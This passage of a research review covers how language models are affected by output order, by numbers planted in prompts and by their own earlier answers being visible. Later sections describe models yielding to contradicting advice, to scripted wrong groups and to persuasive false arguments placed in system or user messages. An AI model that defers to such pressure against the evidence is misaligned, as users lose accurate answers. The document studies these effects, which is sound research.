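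On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, GPT-2 scored 56.4 per cent when it answered first and 35.0 per cent when it reasoned first. A version trained on answers alone scored 52.7 per cent, so most of the gap came from reasoning first lowering the score. Chen and colleagues explain that the model trains on good rationales from the larger model and learns to rely on them, so when it later writes its own, a small mistake leads to a wrong answer. Reasoning first scored slightly higher on GSM8K, but every version solved fewer than 8 per cent of those problems, so the result is weak evidence about which order suits arithmetic.

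They then added a component that chooses an order for each question. It tended to answer questions such as "Is Christmas celebrated during winter?" directly and to reason first about questions that combine several facts. The combined system matched or beat both fixed orders on all twelve datasets. Answering first also made the small models at least 50 times faster, because the program could stop as soon as it had the answer.

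Systems that control vehicles and robots show similar results. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto trained models to choose directions from camera images in underground car parks. Reasoning before choosing raised the F1 score, which balances missed decisions against false ones, from 63.7 to 68.9 for a model with little driving-related training, but lowered it from 73.5 to 72.1 for a model with more training in driving and traffic signs.

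Most comparisons between the orders use separately trained models, so differences in training could explain the results. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single model on an equal mixture of the two orders and testing it in both. It scored 74.0 when it decided first and 71.7 when it reasoned first. The gap is small but much larger than the reported variation of about 0.1.

They also changed the reasoning while keeping the image the same. When they replaced it with a fixed passage recommending a right turn, the score dropped from 72.1 to 11.8. When they kept the model's own description of the scene but reversed words such as "left" and "right", the score dropped to 16.8. The model followed the written conclusion even when the camera image contradicted it. Training on shorter rationales limited to relevant details recovered most of the loss. A reasoning-first model trained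 this way scored 73.9, close to the 74.5 of the best answer-first model.

Lin and colleagues also asked two general video models to answer questions about clips, changing only whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reasoning first. Both models scored 1 to 4 points higher on all three benchmarks when they answered first. A model that reasons first may rely too heavily on its written description of the scene, which leaves out much of what is in the image. Cars and robots also have to react quickly. The driving rationales averaged 130 tokens and the decisions only 3, so a system that gives its decision first and stops there could respond about 44 times faster.

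### When order changes the answers but not the score

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) compared answer-first and reasoning-first replies from two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. They conclude that reliable reasoning-first replies require larger models. Their experiments don't test this, because both models have about 7 billion parameters. The models differ in age and training, and either difference could explain why one benefits more from reasoning first.

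The order made a large difference on some questions. Before training, when an image contradicted a sentence, Qwen's F1 score was 79.2 when it reasoned first and 52.1 when it answered first, while LLaVA's scores were 62.4 and 75.6. After the researchers trained both models on short rationales in both orders, the gaps shrank to between 1 and 5 points, and answering first was slightly better for every type of sentence. On hard general-knowledge questions before training, Qwen again did better reasoning first and LLaVA answering first, but there were only 70 such questions, and Qwen's advantage came from three of them.

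Overall accuracy can hide an order effect, as a test of matching captions to images shows. Qwen had to pick which of two images fit a caption. When the first image was correct, Qwen chose it 71.5 per cent of the time when reasoning first and 42.5 per cent when answering first. When the second image was correct, the figures were 55.5 and 82.5 per cent. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5 per cent reasoning first and 62.5 per cent answering first, because answering first mostly shifted Qwen's preference from the first image to the second.

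LLaVA chose the first image almost every time in both orders. On questions where the second image was correct, its answers therefore matched 99 per cent of the time, but nearly all of them were wrong. Xie treats agreement between orders as a sign of reliability, and agreement did tend to rise with accuracy in that study, but a model with a fixed preference can give the same answer in both orders regardless of the question.

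Reasoning first also produced more replies that the software couldn't read. Qwen sometimes wrapped its output in extra formatting or wrote that none of the options was right. If the software counts these replies as wrong, part of what looks like worse reasoning is a formatting problem.

Some questions have no correct answer, so researchers can only measure whether the response changes. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked models to answer a housing survey as imaginary Americans with a given political party and housing situation. The questions were about support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The models gave their choices alone, before a short explanation or after one, and the researchers made 360 comparisons with the choice-only answers for each model and order:

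| Model | Changed when the choice came first | Changed when the reasons came first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |

The choice-first column roughly shows how much answers vary for other reasons, such as random sampling or small changes in the prompt. For Gemma that variation was tiny, so the explanation must account for most of the 35.3 per cent. For Phi-4 it was large, and giving reasons first added only about 9 points. Gemma's average support fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale, while Phi-4's changes went about equally in both directions and left its average almost unchanged.

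Explanations written before the choice also mentioned distance more often, by 14 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. That may have made the nearby project seem less attractive, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether those mentions caused the changes. The order of choice and explanation could affect the result when models are used to estimate public opinion.

### Which tasks gain from reasoning first

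These results are consistent with each other if reasoning first gives a model extra computation but also risks leading it to follow a bad rationale. Reasoning first then helps if its accuracy, averaged over good and bad rationales, is higher than the accuracy of answering directly. In the worked example from the previous section, reasoning first was right 69.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time when answering directly would gain about 50 points, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time would lose about 10.

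Models tend to do better on calculations with several steps when they reason first. The direct answer is often wrong because the network can do only a limited number of steps before its first word, while a capable model's written steps are usually right. When the model already knows the answer as a fact or can read it directly from a text or image, the direct answer is often good enough. Reasoning first then adds opportunities for error, as in Claude's vampire answer and the small models' commonsense questions.

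For reasoning first to help, the model also has to use its reasoning. On the synthetic puzzle in Ye and Durrett's study, the answers of OPT, an open model from Meta, followed from its reasoning in only 47 per cent of its reasoning-first replies, and reasoning first lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. The answers of text-davinci-002 followed from its reasoning in 85 per cent of such replies, and reasoning first raised its accuracy by about 6 points. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that reasoning first helps more when the answer follows from the reasoning.

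Model size therefore has no simple effect. A stronger model usually writes better rationales, which makes reasoning first more useful, but it also gives better direct answers, which makes reasoning first less necessary. The first effect seems to be stronger when comparing GPT-2, whose reasoning often misled it, with the larger models that gained from reasoning about arithmetic. In the driving experiments, additional training improved the direct answers more, and the benefit of reasoning first disappeared. A later model may not need written steps for a task that requires them today, so developers would have to repeat the comparison with each new model.

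### Visible order after hidden thinking

Very few experiments have directly tested whether the order of the visible reply still matters after hidden thinking. None of the experiments above turned hidden thinking on and then changed only that order. They also used older or smaller models than today's leading systems, many of which think before they reply. The large drops in accuracy are therefore evidence about models that answer without thinking first, and may not apply to models that do.

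The closest case is Video-R1, one of the two video models that Lin and colleagues tested. Its developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning about videos, and it still did better when the prompt told it to answer before reasoning. But this prompt moved the reasoning itself after the answer, so the result does not show what happens when a model thinks privately first and then presents its answer and explanation in either order.

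In theory, hidden thinking should remove most of the loss of accuracy, because the model works through the problem before it writes the first visible line. An effect could still remain, because some systems decide how long to think and might think very little about a question that looks easy, as the car-wash question does. An instruction to answer immediately might also shorten the thinking. Even if the answer is right, the model writes the visible explanation after it, so the explanation may fit the answer without describing the hidden reasoning that led to it.

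A proper test would run the same model with thinking on and off, in both visible orders, using instructions that differ only in the requested order. It would repeat each condition several times, to separate the effect of order from random variation, and record how long the model thought. If hidden thinking removes the problem, the two orders should score about the same with thinking on and differ with it off. If the answer-first instruction also shortens the thinking, any gap that remains with thinking on could again come from lost computation, this time in the hidden reasoning.

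## Experiments that plant a number in the prompt

The comparisons of output order mostly measured lost computation, because the models had no earlier answer to follow. To measure anchoring, researchers put a number in the prompt and check whether the model's estimate moves toward it.

Researchers usually plant the number in one of two ways, both borrowed from psychology. One is to ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number and then ask for an estimate. Huang and colleagues asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, waited for a one-word reply, and then repeated the question without the number. The other is to put the number in an unrelated sentence, such as a count of notifications on a phone, just before a question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. Researchers run each question many times and compare the estimates given with high and low numbers,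 or with and without a number.

The comparison question is harder to interpret. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords seems to suggest that 2,500 is roughly right, so a model that doesn't know the answer has some reason to move toward it, which it wouldn't have if the number came from a slot machine. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates the influence of a plausible hint from that of an irrelevant number by showing each model the same number twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Jhang computes the anchoring index on logarithms, so that an estimate 10 per cent too high counts the same for a small quantity as for a large one. Subtracting the index for the random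 number from the index for the reliable source shows how far a model distinguishes evidence from noise.

### An early test with three GPT models

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, took 62 questions from a game in which people predict everyday events such as stock prices, flight times and the weather. Each question came with a first hint, usually a relevant fact, and two more hints, one low and one high. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 pm. The first hint gave the previous Sunday's temperature as 68°F, and the other two gave players' predictions of 60°F and 76°F. The control prompt contained only the first hint, and the other prompts added either the low hint or the high one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

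The answers usually differed in the same direction as the hints. On the 54 questions with a relevant first hint, Lou and Sun counted 11 exceptions in 162 comparisons, but their printed results show 14. Most of the exceptions came from GPT-3.5, whose answers varied more from run to run. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45.

The added hints shifted answers most on the 12 questions where they were other players' predictions. On one of these questions, the two predictions were 150,000 apart, and each model's average answers under the two predictions were also 150,000 apart, for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models seem to have adopted the prediction they saw. This is not clearly a mistake, since a forecast is evidence and the models had little other information.

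Lou and Sun then tried to reduce the effect on these 12 questions by asking the models to reason step by step, state general principles first, ignore the hint, or reflect on their answer and correct it. None of the four remedies worked reliably. When they told GPT-4o to ignore the hint, the gap between its answers under the low and high hints grew on nine of the 12 questions. This is a more serious failure than following the hint without such an instruction, because the user had asked the model not to use it. However, the instruction described the source as an expert, which may have made the number more persuasive.

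Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, its average answer was then close to its answer with neither prediction. For Ottawa, it answered about 61°F with the low prediction, 76°F with the high one, 68.5°F with both and 68°F with neither.

This success depends heavily on where the predictions lie. Tom's and Sally's predictions average 68°F, which is also the temperature in the first hint, so GPT-4 could have reached 68 by averaging the two or by repeating the hint. On the other four questions, the two predictions were not on opposite sides of the control answer, and GPT-4's answer was well away from it when both were shown. On one of these, GPT-4 answered 6 with neither prediction and 10 with both. To cancel an anchor this way, a user would need a second number about as far from the unbiased answer on the opposite side, so they would already have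 to know roughly what that answer is.

The control prompt also contained a number. In 78 of 108 control experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same answer all 30 times. When the first hint was irrelevant to the question, their answers varied widely. The experiment therefore measures how far a second number shifts a model's answer away from the first, which may also have acted as an anchor.

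### A hundred obscure questions

Huang and colleagues built a larger test from 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with an irrelevant number. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted the questions. People then chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to have learned, so the test covers how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks instead of how tall it is.

They counted a comparison question as anchored if the estimates under the high and low numbers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers, they compared answers with and without the added sentence and required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20 per cent. By these rules, between 22 and 61 per cent of questions showed anchoring, depending on the model:

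| Model | Comparison questions | Irrelevant numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The gap between the columns matters more than the ranking. Stronger models were much better at ignoring irrelevant numbers, but a comparison question still shifted their answers about a third of the time. This may be because they treat the number in a comparison question as a hint about the answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two columns use different questions and different counting rules.

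The rule for irrelevant numbers also ignores the direction of the change. An answer that moved 25 per cent in the opposite direction from the planted number would count as anchored, and so would one that changed because a sentence was added, whatever number it contained. The figures in that column therefore measure how often answers changed, and anchoring is one possible cause.

### Reading the shift from the model's probabilities

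When a model's output probabilities are available, researchers can read directly how likely it is to give each answer, which is faster than asking the same question a hundred times. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this with six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The prompts followed the spinner experiment described earlier but asked what share of United Nations members belong to other groups, such as Asian or English-speaking countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, and took the average answer weighted by probability.

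A high number usually raised this average. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, or an index of about 0.13. The shift varied widely between models, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Shifts were still mostly upward with other pairs, such as 20 and 75, so the models were not just reacting to the well-known textbook pair.

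Valencia-Clavijo also estimated how much the number contributed to the model's answers. The prompt had four parts: the spinner sentence, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the number. Keeping or deleting each part gives 16 possible prompts. The number's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value, is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the number is added to each of the eight combinations of the other parts.

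These contributions often disagreed with the shifts. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, the high number usually raised the estimate but had a smaller average contribution than the low one. Both can happen because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers. If a high number adds 1 to the log-probability of "60%" and subtracts 1 from that of "20%", the estimate rises but the average contribution stays at zero. The shift in the estimate is the more informative measure of anchoring.

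### Confidence protects a model even when it is wrong

Models are much easier to anchor on some questions than on others. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested several versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that they were less susceptible to the anchor when they were more confident in their answers. Confident models resisted the anchor even when they were wrong, and unconfident models moved toward it even when they had been right.

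The earlier arithmetic of belief updating suggests an explanation, since a push that changes an undecided model's answer barely affects a confident one. A confident model may therefore be just as sensitive to the number internally, but favor its own answer too strongly for the number to make much difference.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models were unlikely to know, so their percentages describe models that are mostly guessing. Anchoring should be rarer on familiar facts and common on forecasts, prices and other estimates for which no model has a firm answer. Resisting an anchor suggests that a model has a firm answer, but it is not good evidence that the answer is correct.

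### Following the number through the network

Two studies looked for the parts of a network responsible for anchoring. Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They first ran the prompt normally and saved the network's internal activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the important words, including the planted number and the words "higher" and "lower". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activation for one word at one layer. If the output moved back toward that of the normal run, the restored activation carried information that mattered to the output.

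On the comparison questions, restoring the number or the words "higher" and "lower" helped mainly in the layers before the middle of the network. Attention copies information from one word's position to later positions as the text passes through the layers, so by the middle of the network the anchor's influence may already have reached the position where the model writes its answer. Restoring the original word would then achieve little. The result shows where the information leaves the planted number, but it doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that anchoring is a shallow effect that reasoning could dilute.

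Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 estimation questions from a collection of human anchoring studies into multiple-choice questions with nine options each, including the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence before the question mentioned a slot machine showing one of the anchors, and the model had to reply with the letter of an option.

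Each prompt had a matched control that replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so the two prompts differed only in whether they contained the number. The answer options were also shuffled, because models sometimes prefer a particular letter or position.

The four models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Base versions are trained only to predict text, while instruction-tuned versions are trained further to follow requests. In all four, low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it. High anchors produced both the smallest shift, about 2 per cent of the range of options in the instruction-tuned Llama, and the largest, 20 per cent in the instruction-tuned Qwen.

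To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number for each prompt. They used the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

A fall in m means the anchor option has become more likely relative to the correct one. If m falls from 2 to 1, for instance, the correct option goes from about 7.4 times as likely as the anchor option to about 2.7 times as likely. On average, m fell for every model and both kinds of anchor. For high anchors, the average change ranged from −0.31 in the base Llama to −7.10 in the instruction-tuned Qwen. The measure is an imperfect substitute for the shift in the average answer, since the correlation between them ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

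They then treated the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. The edges are the pathways that carry one node's output to another. They used gradients to estimate how much each node or edge contributed to the change in m, then ranked them.

To test the ranking, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked parts as they were, and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. If m is 3 for the control prompt, 1 for the anchored prompt and 2.5 for the mixed run, the kept parts have recovered 1.5 points of the 2-point gap, or 75 per cent. Repeating this with different shares of the network kept gives a curve, and the area under it is high when a small share recovers most of the gap.

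Pathways recovered the gap much better than components did. The best method for ranking pathways scored between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.71 for the best method for ranking components and 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets of pathways. Pathways have an advantage partly because selecting one includes only a single connection, while selecting a component includes everything it sends out. Still, the result is a reason not to look for a few "anchoring components" to switch off, because the same component may pass on the planted number along one route and useful information along another.

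About two thirds of the top 5 per cent of pathways were the same for low and high anchors, and a ranking made with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Rankings carried over less reliably between base and instruction-tuned models. For low anchors in the base Qwen, the top 5 per cent of pathways recovered 92 per cent of the gap when the ranking came from that model, but only 29 per cent when it came from the instruction-tuned version. A developer who found a way to block these pathways would have to check that it still worked after further training.

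The important pathways began in the early layers of the Llama models but in the middle-to-late layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues traced only a Llama model, so their finding about early layers may not apply to other models. Both studies examined the next word or letter the model would write, with no reasoning beforehand.

### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning might weaken an anchor by giving the model other things to base its estimate on. The two reasoning models in the study by Huang and colleagues had the lowest overall rates. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found weaker anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. But reasoning models also differ from older ones in size and training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

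Huang and colleagues also used a language model to check how often DeepSeek-R1's reasoning explicitly mentioned the anchor. Mentions were more common on the questions that showed anchoring. The reasoning may have spread the anchor's influence, or DeepSeek-R1 may have discussed the number more on subjects where its knowledge was weaker.

They also tested remedies, and prompts that asked for more thought had mixed results. The most successful prompt told the model to work out its own criteria before accepting any reference value, gave it up to 128 tokens to do so, and then asked for a final answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the share of comparison questions that showed anchoring from 38 to 19 per cent, but the share for questions with irrelevant numbers rose slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share for questions with irrelevant numbers rose from 35 to 50 per cent, which cancelled out the improvement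 on comparison questions. Asking Qwen to rethink its answer raised its overall anchoring rate from 40 to 48 per cent. Adding a helpful background fact raised Llama's overall rate from 35 to 51 per cent, possibly because such facts often contain another number.

A direct test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, attempted this with seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The 30 short management scenarios covered six biases, and five of the scenarios were about anchoring. The models chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and Kraishan limited their hidden thinking to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

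The limits did not work as intended. Claude's average thinking rose from 0 to 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens each model actually used.

Anchoring appeared in all seven models. The anchor moved the average choice by 16 per cent of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale, and its pull did not reliably weaken as the models thought more. The best evidence on the effect of thinking comes from Claude and GPT-5.1, because the same model answered with thinking on and off. With only five anchoring scenarios, though, the study could easily miss a moderate reduction in anchoring. It also provides little evidence about long reasoning, since Claude averaged at most 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 far fewer.

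More thinking may not help much with questions like estimating a future sales figure. Written steps help with arithmetic because the model can check each step against the problem. An estimate allows fewer such checks, and a model with no better starting point may reason from the anchor.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five scenarios, but only by 1.5 per cent of the scale on average, or about a tenth of the original effect. Two of the seven models did not improve. The main test gave p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A simpler test that counts only how many scenarios improved gave 0.063, the lowest value possible with five scenarios, so it could not have reached significance. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and is worth testing in a larger trial, but even if the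 effect is real, most of the anchoring would remain.

### How the design can decide the result

Small design choices can reverse the apparent direction of anchoring. When Owusu and colleagues varied the number of answer options, the instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction under both anchors on 66 per cent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 per cent with two. With two options, its answers moved away from the anchors on average. Someone who tested only that version could have reported that the model was immune to anchoring or even overcorrected for it.

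Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, studied this problem more systematically by running an anchoring experiment in 2,430 ways. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and the choice to keep or remove outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1. By choosing which versions to report, a researcher could conclude that language models anchor like people, do not anchor at all, or move away from anchors. The selected results could even include three models from different companies, which would make the finding look robust.

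Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. The range exaggerates how much published averages could differ, because each version used one model and one question, while the larger studies average over dozens of questions. Some of the variation also comes from real differences between models, or between questions in how reliably models can answer them.

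The formula for the index adds to the spread because it divides the difference between estimates by the distance between the anchors, which makes random variation matter more when the anchors are close together. If two sets of estimates differ by 8 by chance, the index is 0.08 when the anchors are 100 apart and 0.8 when they are 10 apart. Extreme values are therefore likely to be most common with close anchors and noisy answers.

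Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses, exact prompts, models and analysis before collecting data, and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Kraishan fixed the 30 scenarios before the first experimental call, and Jhang published a full plan before collecting the main data. Researchers can also register a grid of experiment versions in advance and report every result, which would show whether anchoring is widespread or comes mainly from a few models, questions or ways of presenting the number.

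## Experiments that leave an earlier answer in view

The anchors in the previous section were numbers that someone else supplied. In an ordinary conversation, the earlier answer in the transcript is usually the model's own. When the user objects or asks for a second look, the presence of that answer could make the model repeat it even if it is wrong, or the objection could make the model change it too easily even if it is right. To separate the two effects, researchers ask the second question with the first answer in the transcript and again without it. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember what they said. A language model with no added memory feature retains nothing between calls and works only from the text it receives, so deleting the answer from that text removes it completely.

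### A first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this comparison mainly on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Gemma output a letter for each answer, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. Its answers were correct about three quarters of the time.

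A second prompt repeated the question and added advice from another language model, supposedly trained on the same data. The researchers had invented this model, so they could choose its advice and its stated accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was replaced by "xx", and the stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Gemma's first answer was either visible above the advice or also replaced by "xx". Gemma gave a final answer to every question in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

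Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. Most changes followed advice that contradicted the first answer. After such advice, Gemma changed its answer 39.2 per cent of the time with the first answer visible and 85.0 per cent with it hidden. When the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

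Part of this gap comes from random sampling. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma was answering again and sometimes produced the other letter. The averages imply that this happened in about 12 per cent of trials with blank advice. The confidence scores are better evidence that seeing the earlier answer biases the model. A model's own earlier guess adds no new information, so seeing it should leave confidence unchanged. With blank advice, Gemma's final confidence matched the ideal value almost exactly when its answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term psychologists use for a similar tendency in people.

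Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also switched answers less often, by an average of 17 and 15 percentage points, when their first answers were visible. The early reasoning model o1-preview switched in 18.1 per cent of trials with the answer visible and 42.6 per cent with it hidden, so thinking before the reply did not remove the effect. The researchers tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition and could not measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model switched more often after agreement than after contradiction, which suggests it did not understand the advice.

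Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested whether a visible answer also protects a model from a group. The model first completed a factual statement, such as one naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the model to complete the statement again. The comparison used only facts that the model had got right the first time. In one variation, the words "(answer submitted)" replaced its first answer, and in another it had no earlier turn at all. The table shows how often each model adopted the group's answer:

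| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the models gave in to the group less often when their earlier answer was visible, while Llama gave in more often. Llama was tested in a chat format with the group speaking in the user's turn, and the others were tested with a plain transcript, so the difference may come from the format as well as the model. The placeholder "(answer submitted)" may also have an effect, since Qwen3.5-4B gave in far more often after it than with no earlier turn. Even with no earlier turn, Qwen's rate was 54 points higher than with its answer visible. Ni and Zou describe these comparisons as exploratory.

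A model that switched to the group's answer may still have retained the knowledge behind its first answer. Each statement depended on an unstated middle step, such as the country in the Sagrada Família example. Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activations just before the second answer. With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original middle step more strongly than an unrelated one, even when they repeated the group's answer.

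### Too much weight on contradiction

Kumaran and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. When Gemma could not see its first answer and received contradicting advice from a source with 50 per cent accuracy, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent, even though such advice carries no information on a two-option question. For a source with 60 per cent accuracy, the threshold was 92 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a model that is initially 90 per cent confident should still be about 86 per cent confident after contradicting advice from the 60 per cent source, and should keep its answer.

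On average, contradicting advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice raised it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. This differs from a general tendency to defer, which would also exaggerate the effect of agreeing advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too ready to yield to disagreement, but they did not test models without that training.

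A model's bias toward an answer it can see and its overreaction to contradiction can cancel out. After Gemma received advice contradicting its first answer, its confidence in that answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. In the larger Gemma, showing the answer brought confidence to within a point of the ideal. The effect of contradiction was much stronger in GPT-4o, whose confidence was still 25 points too low with the answer visible. It changed its answer after 84 per cent of contradictions when it could see its first answer and 88 per cent when it could not. A model that looks well balanced under criticism may therefore have two large errors that offset each other, and hiding its first answer would expose one of them.

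### Is the model just copying?

A model might keep a visible answer simply because it repeats the last letter in its context. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it always got right, choosing which of two numbers was even, and replaced its first answer with the wrong letter. Gemma changed the wrong letter 74.5 per cent of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was processing the question again and not only copying. It still kept the wrong letter in about a quarter of trials, so it may have copied the letter in some of them.

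Another possibility is that any text in the prompt outweighs facts stored in the network, regardless of its content. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were there alongside the first answer. Gemma switched in 17.2 per cent of trials with its answer visible and 33.2 per cent with it hidden. This 16-point gap is slightly smaller than the 19-point gap in the original experiment. The paper reports the difference between the two gaps as insignificant in the main text but significant in a figure caption. In either case, most of the effect remained.

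### Whose answer is it?

In a third control, the prompt said that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma switched in 33.2 per cent of trials when it could see the answer and 31.3 per cent when it could not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer easier to dismiss.

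Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, so that it appeared to be the model's own or the user's. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open-weight models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points.

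Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted all four options of each question in turn, so the model had not chosen most of the answers labelled as its own, and its confidence rose because of the label. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 198 to 315 per cent when the options appeared in the model's turn and 135 to 243 per cent when they appeared in the user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence, as they propose, therefore reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

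The label also affects whether models point out mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent, a measure of how often models miss errors in their own output that they catch when the errors come from outside. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could often find the errors but did not check for them without a prompt.

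Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a wrong step such as "5 × 16 = 96" from a model's own reasoning and presented it as a user message, tool output or stored memory. Explicit corrections rose significantly in ten of twelve settings, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 87 per cent of them when they appeared as memories. Final answers barely improved, because the models had often already reached the right result without mentioning the mistake.

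That experiment changed more than the label. The relabelled error was an extra copy near the end of the prompt, while the baseline had only the original, and the repetition may have drawn attention to the error. Each setting also had only 30 problems. Together, these studies give good evidence that an ownership label affects a model's confidence and how readily it criticises, but weaker evidence about whether the label changes the final answer.

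### The position of a wrong answer

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026; a different Ni from the group experiment) put the same wrong advice in three different places in the prompt. The model, Qwen3.5-27B with its hidden thinking turned off, answered MMLU-Pro questions cut down to four options, writing two to four sentences of reasoning before each choice. The main comparison used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening tests.

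The advice named the wrong option that the model found most tempting. Sometimes it was a bare note, such as "The answer is B." Sometimes a false argument followed, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. Ni put the advice at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message), at the start of the user's message before the question, or after the options and just before the instruction to answer. The error rates below average over two sources, a session organiser and another participant, and over confident and hesitant wording:

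| Position of the advice | Bare note | Note with false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 10.9% | 61.7% |
| User's message, before the question | 14.3% | 67.2% |
| After the options | 21.7% | 40.4% |

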